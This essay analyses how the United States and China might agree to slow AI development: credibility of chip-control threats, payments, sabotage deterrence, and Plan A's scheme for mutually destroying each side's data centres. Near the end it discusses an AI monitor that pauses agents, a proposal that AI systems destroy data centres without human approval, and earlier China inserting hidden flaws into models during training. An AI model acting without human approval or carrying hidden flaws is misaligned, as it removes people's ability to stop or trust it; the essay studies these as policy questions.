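Beijing also has to believe that Washington would carry out its threat to throttle China. If throttling would lower the American score from 50 to 45, Washington would do better to back down after a refusal. If throttling would widen the American lead enough to raise the score to 55, the threat would be credible, and the United States would still prefer equal ceilings at 60. If throttling were worth 65, the United States would rather throttle China than sign. The strategy therefore works only if Washington values throttling at more than 50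 but less than 60. Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, argued that tighter controls would only speed up China's self-reliance, which implies a score below 50. People who expect a longer lead to be decisive may put it above 60.

A threat to cut trade broadly is hard to believe. McFaul's *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026) estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. It later suspended controls until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, but in September the White House was still trying to restore adequate shipments. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to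 Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) links the loosening of American chip controls to fear of such disruption. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Bessent said that the United States did not want to decouple, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A threat confined to chips is more believable. Rhodium Group calls the November rule on rented chips the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. The Commerce Department issued it days before Trump left for China, and the summit went ahead anyway. Chip controls probably do hurt Chinese AI companies, since Anthropic cites executives at leading ones who say scarce compute is a chief constraint.

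Washington has also shown that it will sell access for money. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). By December it had approved sales of the better H200. Bessent has since reported few Chinese orders for the H200, so threatening to withhold that chip might achieve little, whereas equipment and cloud access give Washington more leverage.

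But the United States has already used many of these measures without asking China to slow down in return. A threat has no bargaining value if China suffers the penalty whether or not it signs. Washington would have to offer to lift existing controls or hold back new ones, and some American experts oppose even discussing this. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose leaving export controls out of the talks and limiting them to exchanging technical best practices.

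### What Beijing has said

On 14 September 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to calls by American AI executives for a slowdown. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes Guo as calling for "open and inclusive development of AI" and warning against confrontation and "vicious competition". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, read this as a rejection of slowing down. But the essay that prompted Guo's remarks, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for continued chip restrictions alongside a slowdown and warned about the danger of a Chinese lead, and Guo may have been objecting mainly to those parts.

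Other statements address rank and pressure more directly. In April the ministry denied American accusations about intellectual property and demanded an end to "technological coercion" (Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026). In June it said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). After the United States threatened sanctions over distillation in July, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and added that distillation was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). These statements suggest that Beijing responds to public threats with open defiance, so a throttling threat might work better in private. They don't show what terms China would accept.

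Chinese scholars have been more hopeful. After the Beijing summit in May, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. A separate Fudan commentary discussed an Anthropic proposal for leading laboratories to slow or pause together, and noted the proposal's strict limits.

China's position could also change with its view of the danger. Leicht and Singer think this may happen as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Shanghai AI Lab has tested models for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his own company's. If such findings lowered China's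 score for the race from 40 to below 35, China would accept equal ceilings without any threat.

### Where the talks stand

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. Singer explains that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to lift export controls.

The subject came up again at the Beijing summit in May 2026 and in September, when officials discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington, and their governments agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks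 and benefits. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The next exchange was due in November. Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

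Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

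These results closely match R Street's advice: a dialogue, a crisis channel and an understanding about military AI, with no binding limit on development. They include no caps, chip declarations or inspections, so they leave both countries' breakout times unchanged. The incident channel might shorten the response to an accident, because a government could explain what had happened before others assumed the worst. But a government that was breaking out would be very unlikely to use the channel to report itself.

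Beijing also has no obvious reason to offer limits for the sake of good relations. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that analysts think Trump gained little from the year's three summits and Xi emerged stronger.

### Paying the slower party

The United States could also persuade China to sign by offering it something in return instead of threatening it. In the invented example, the United States values a freeze 20 points more than the race, while China values it 15 points less. If the United States could give China something worth between 15 and 20 points, both would gain by signing. A credible threat of throttling would reduce the amount China needs to just over five points.

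China's negotiators have seemed to want chips more than any other concession, but Singer argues that Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments. Extra chips would also shorten China's breakout time. Letting China rent chips in inspected data centres abroad would be safer, but Beijing might dislike depending on a rival's permission.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests two other incentives: access to the previous generation of American models, and a direct share of the economic gains from American AI. A share of the gains would do the least to shorten a breakout, at least while controls limited what the money could buy. Access to older models would be valuable only if the American lead were wide. With a gap of about seven months, the previous American generation may be little better than China's own best models, and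 access would give Chinese companies more outputs to distil.

Any payment raises a problem of trust. If the United States promised to share its gains for 20 years, it could stop after five, and China, as the slower party, could do little to make it resume. If the United States paid everything at the start, it would have nothing left to withhold if China cheated. Yearly payments, each made after a successful inspection, would limit what either side could lose at once.

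A government that fears what its rival might do with a lead may care more about guarantees than about payments. Goldstein and Salib's objection concerns permanent second place, so one guarantee would be a date after which the ranking could change. Finke's five-year limit would provide this, as would a Chinese cap that rose a little each year, though Americans who want to keep the lead would be less willing to accept either. The parties could also restrict how the leader uses its AI. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is a small step towards this, but inspectors would find such a promise much harder to check than the number of chips.

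## Can the threat of sabotage stand in for equal margins?

Sabotage deterrence would leave breakout times unequal but aim to remove the advantage of a shorter one. If each side could disable the other's AI project before it finished, a party that needed a month to break out would gain no more by trying than one that needed two years.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made the best-known case for relying on the threat of sabotage in March 2025, under the name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded an AI data company. They argue that a state would fear for its survival if a rival alone built superintelligence, and that AI projects are easier to attack than to defend because data centres are expensive, exposed and slow to replace. They conclude that a state close to superintelligence should expect an attack, and would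 do better to develop AI at a pace its rivals can accept.

An attack is a kind of response, so the time it takes counts as response time. For the slow party, attacking has a great advantage over restarting its own programme, because it doesn't matter how long that programme would need to catch up. If detection takes a day and an attack three days, the other parties have 32 days to spare against the large party's 36-day breakout. But if they discover the breakout only on day 60, as in the original example, the attack finishes 27 days too late.

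The threat therefore works only if the rival sees the breakout in time, its attack succeeds, the damage lasts, and the party tempted to break out believes that the attack will come.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney considers the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives a personal estimate for each.

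| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it restrains the United States. If each claim were 80% likely, the chance would still be about half.

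Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely, and thinks the last stage of progress to superintelligence will probably take months or years, which is slow enough to notice. A sudden advance in algorithms could still surprise China. Influential people there also seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so officials might see a breakout without recognizing it.

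Even a well-informed government would have to decide when to act. A nuclear launch is a single event, but a leader could enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that vague limits can also deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but the risk probably makes it more careful. An agreement would help by putting a limit in writing, though a government might still hesitate to attack over a training run slightly above it.

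A harsher punishment does little to make up for slow detection. In Gan's main example, a party caught cheating ends up in a race that it values at 1.0. If sabotage cut that value to zero, which Gan assigns to a catastrophe that destroys everything, the critical window would shrink from 6.89 months to about 4.4. If the window were one month, the parties could afford only enough monitoring to catch 5% of breakouts. Deterrence would then require a punishment worth about minus 9.8, far worse than total destruction.

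The injured party must also prefer attacking to accepting defeat. Delaney thinks China would fear retaliation, especially for physical attacks on American soil, and that Washington could increase this fear by promising a severe response in advance. China has also issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence. In Gan's example, waiting while a rival breaks out is worth 0.6. If a successful attack led to an even race worth 1.0, and a war would destroy everything, attacking would make sense only if the chance of war were below 40%. If the attacker expected only a third of the control from that race, the race would be worth no more than waiting, so any risk of war would make attacking irrational.

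Washington would find it hard to reassure Beijing by promising not to use a decisive advantage, because nobody could hold it to that promise once it had the advantage. Delaney expects a government that fears for its survival to take large risks. A China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for Washington to back down.

### How long would the damage last?

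A model published in July 2026 estimates how much attacks on computing power would delay the United States and China. It forecasts when each country would reach a target level of effective compute, such as the amount needed for superintelligence. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute, and its share falls to 9% by the date of the attack because the model assumes that the United States partly closes off imports, smuggling and rented chips. In the model, a country's algorithms improve faster when it has more compute. The model then removes some of a country's compute and measures how much later that country reaches the target.

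| What the attacker destroys | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of existing compute, once | Very little |
| Chip production only | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both | A similar peak delay that fades more slowly |
| Both, and then 90% of all new compute | The longest delay |

In no scenario did an attack in the last year before superintelligence delay it by more than three years.

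Losing 90% of a country's compute matters so little because most of the compute it will use has not been built yet. Suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every six months, as in Gan's main example, and an attack destroys 90 of its 100 units.

| Months after the attack | Stock without an attack | Stock after the attack | Months behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 200 | 110 | 5 |
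| 12 | 400 | 310 | 2 |
| 24 | 1,600 | 1,510 | Less than 1 |

The country would also lose some research in the meantime, but within six months it would have more chips than before the attack.

A government can recover even faster by pooling the compute that survives an attack. In the model, it can give 90% of this compute to its leading company, which then uses all of it for AI research. This nearly cancels the delay from an attack on both data centres and chip production. If the leading company held 20% of the country's chips beforehand, an attack that destroyed 80% of all the chips would leave it with 18% of the original stock, almost as many as before. An attack that destroyed only half would leave it with 45%, more than twice as many as before, so a limited attack could speed up the project it was meant to stop.

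These results assume that the victim keeps building as fast as it planned. Private investors might refuse to pay for new data centres that an enemy could destroy, and the delay would then last longer unless the government paid instead. On the other hand, the model assumes that the attacker destroys the stated share.

The model also describes a race, but an attack could do more lasting damage under an agreement that had already limited chip production. If the large party in the running example lost 90% of its 800,000 chips, it would need 362 days for the forbidden run instead of 36. If its factories could make only a quarter of the original stock each year, replacing the lost chips would take 3.6 years. A cap on factories would therefore strengthen the threat of sabotage as well as slow an open breakout.

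The timing of the attack would still matter a great deal. If it came on day 10 of the large party's run, the surviving chips would finish the run on day 272. If it came on day 30, they would finish on day 92, provided the party had saved its partly trained model. The later attack would destroy as many chips but delay the run by less than two months. Governments are most likely to have convincing evidence of a breakout near its end, when an attack would cause the least delay.

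The time gained might also be worth less than the same time under a voluntary pause. An attacked government would probably disperse its project, move it into protected sites under military control, and look for ways to defeat the attacker. These are poor conditions for careful safety research or for negotiating inspections.

### The slower party may be the weaker saboteur

In the July 2026 model, an American attack on China's computing power is enormously difficult and a Chinese attack on the United States is almost infeasible. Either attacker would have to destroy several dozen sites belonging to a nuclear power. China would have more sites to destroy and less ability to strike far from home. It also relies heavily on American-designed chips, so an attack on American chip supplies would reduce its own. If the United States retaliated in kind, China would end up further behind than before.

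Sabotage could widen the gap in the running example. Suppose the large party can destroy 90% of the medium party's chips, while the medium party can destroy only 30% of the large party's.

| | Large party | Medium party |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time before the attacks | 36 days | 289 days |
| Chips left after the attacks | 560,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout time after the attacks | 52 days | 7.9 years |

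The large party is eight times as fast as the medium party before the attacks and 56 times as fast afterwards. To slow the large party to 289 days, the medium party would have to destroy seven eighths of its rival's chips without losing any of its own. Because the threat is so unequal, it mainly restrains the party that was already slower.

Delaney is more hopeful that a determined China could sabotage American AI without using nuclear weapons. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Delaney counts any delay of at least six months as success and includes means other than strikes on computing power. But a six-month delay would help China only if it could use the time to catch up or reach a settlement.

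Other countries might make the threat instead. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason than China to attack, because Russia has no other way to compete in AI. A nuclear power with no AI industry could threaten both leaders, and they would find it hard to retaliate in kind because it would have no data centres to lose. But it would still have to convince them that it would risk a nuclear war over their data centres.

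### Cyberattacks and smaller attacks

Cyberattacks would suit a weaker party better than missile strikes, because they need no forces near the target and states already tolerate them from one another far more readily. Delaney expects that China would start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate before anything worse.

Cyberattacks are hard to repeat because each one reveals the flaw it exploited, which the victim then repairs. After a few serious incidents, companies would probably disconnect their most important systems from outside networks and screen their staff more carefully. The July 2026 model does not estimate how long cyberattacks would delay a project, and its author regards this as an open question.

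A short delay could still help against a short breakout. If others detect the large party's breakout within a day and need 30 days for their main response, they have five days to spare. A cyberattack that delayed the large party by 60 days would give them 65. The attack would only have to slow the project until sanctions or another response took effect.

Doubt can have some of the same effects as physical sabotage. Delaney points out that China might insert hidden flaws into American models during training, or merely claim that it had. American commanders might then hesitate to use those models, which would delay a military advantage even if every data centre kept running. China could easily make such a claim, but Washington might soon learn to ignore it.

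Small physical attacks are politically easier than large ones, because the attacker can describe them as limited and immediately offer talks. But in the model, small attacks on existing compute achieve almost nothing.

Sabotage deterrence also requires projects to stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that its supporters might build data centres in remote places, to limit deaths and escalation, and forgo the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could see and disrupt the work. The weaker security would also help a rival steal trained models, which would shorten the rival's breakout time. A government that preferred to race would instead disperse or harden its data centres. The richer party could afford more protection, so the slower party's threat of sabotage would probably weaken first.

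### Making both sides vulnerable by agreement

Plan A tries to solve this problem by giving each side an agreed way to destroy the chips that the other adds under the deal. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, governments enter this "mutually assured compute destruction" deliberately. The new American data centres would be within China's reach, so China would not need to be able to strike the United States.

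In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes two ways to put a rival's chips out of action. New chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received codes from the rival country. Because somebody might find a way around this, each country would also put its new data centres in a third country close to its rival, such as Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones. If the deal collapsed, Chinese forces could move to seize the data centres in Mongolia, and the American operators would destroy the chips before China could take them. The United States could do the same to the Chinese data centres in Canada. Kokotajlo hopes that this would cause economic damage but few deaths, whereas missile strikes on data centres near Washington could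 start a world war.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains why the sites should be so close to the rival. If they were farther away, the two sides might fight over them, the owner might manage to hold them, or the rival might decide that destroying them was not worth the effort.

The effect on breakout times depends on whether both switches work. Suppose A has 35 million new chips abroad and 800,000 in reserve at home, while B has 20 million abroad and 80,000 in reserve. The totals are invented, but the ratios follow Plan A's projection for American and Chinese compute in 2040 and its rule that reserves reflect the balance before the deal.

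| New chips destroyed | A's time for a 10^27 FLOP run | B's time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 hours | 35 hours |
| Both sides' | 36 days | 362 days |
| Only B's | 19 hours | 362 days |
| Only A's | 36 days | 35 hours |

If both sides lose their new chips, both breakout times grow from hours to weeks or months, so others again have some chance to respond. But A's advantage in chips also rises from less than 2:1 to 10:1. Forethought argues that China would therefore hesitate to destroy American data centres, since doing so would worsen its position in the race afterwards. If the slower party held a larger reserve, its threat would be more believable, but its breakout time after a collapse would also be shorter.

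Forethought's main objection is to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Fear of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack, but under Plan A it would discourage the punishment for cheating. If the United States cheated, China would have to give up its own data centres to destroy the American ones, and the United States might already have copied its best models and algorithms elsewhere.

Kokotajlo accepts that governments would suffer enormous losses if they carried out the threat. He considers this useful, because otherwise they might threaten each other's computers over a tariff. He expects them to accept such losses only to prevent something worse. But he also describes a case in which a new president presses ahead because superintelligence seems probably safe, and he concedes that other countries might not dare to act. He thinks that would still be better than today's race, since everyone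 would have had several more years to study the danger.

That defence is reasonable for a breakout whose danger is uncertain, but carrying out the threat would require more destruction as the agreement went on. Forethought points out that destroying chips would not be enough if the cheat could quickly make more. Plan A's governments would also have to destroy factories and robots, which would eventually make up most of the physical economy. The threat would therefore become harder to believe just as growing stocks of chips made breakouts faster.

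Plan A depends heavily on this threat. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks building more data centres is wise only if the benefits are large and verification and mutual destruction are both reliable. If governments would not carry out the destruction, that is a reason not to let the stock of chips grow.

### False alarms and stolen switches

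A response measured in hours leaves little time to check the evidence. If monitoring had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a convincing false alarm each day, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 31%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require limiting false alarms to about one in a thousand years. Human judgement could catch some of the errors, but Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy data centres without human approval as stocks of chips grow. That would make the response faster and the threat more credible, but nobody would be able to stop a mistaken attack.

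OpenAI has faced a smaller version of this choice. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the company's new emergency brake, in which an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour by an AI agent. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Stopping by default is tolerable because the company can restart the agent later. Chips that need a rival's codes could work the same way. A government could withhold the codes first, investigate, and order destruction only if the other side resisted. Regular tests could reveal whether someone had disabled the switch, because chips that kept running without codes would be strong evidence of cheating.

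The agreed version also creates a motive to strike first. In the example, A is ten times as strong as B if both sides lose their new chips, but almost 450 times as strong if only B does. If only A loses its new chips, B has 25 times as many chips as A. Each side would gain by secretly disabling the switch on its own chips or by securing its foreign sites before the other could reach them. Forethought describes a cheater that breaks the monitoring, copies out its progress, prepares to defend its data centres, and stands ready to destroy its rival's as soon as anyone notices. In a crisis, a government that suspected such preparations would have reason to act before it was sure. Friedman likewise objects, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily make an agreement stable.

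Forethought would forbid any American military presence near the American sites and apply the same rule to other countries. This would make the sites harder to defend in a breakout, but also leave them exposed to everyone else. Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of as countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo agrees that the hosts would gain real power over the chips, and expects difficult bargaining over who could destroy what. More AI powers would add complications. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, America would have to rely on China to stop a European breakout.

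Anyone who stole the codes, or blocked their delivery, could shut down a country's new chips without either government deciding to. Codes that stayed valid for a month would protect against short interruptions, but A could complete the forbidden run in 19 hours. The codes would have to expire within hours to stop the run in time, so even a brief communications failure could halt much of the world's AI.

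Control by several governments might reduce these risks. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* extends MAIM with a proposed international organization that would control computing resources. If the organization needed several members' approval to shut down a site, a thief or a frightened government would find it harder to misuse the switch. But the members would need time to agree, and a country breaking out could try to persuade one of them to refuse.
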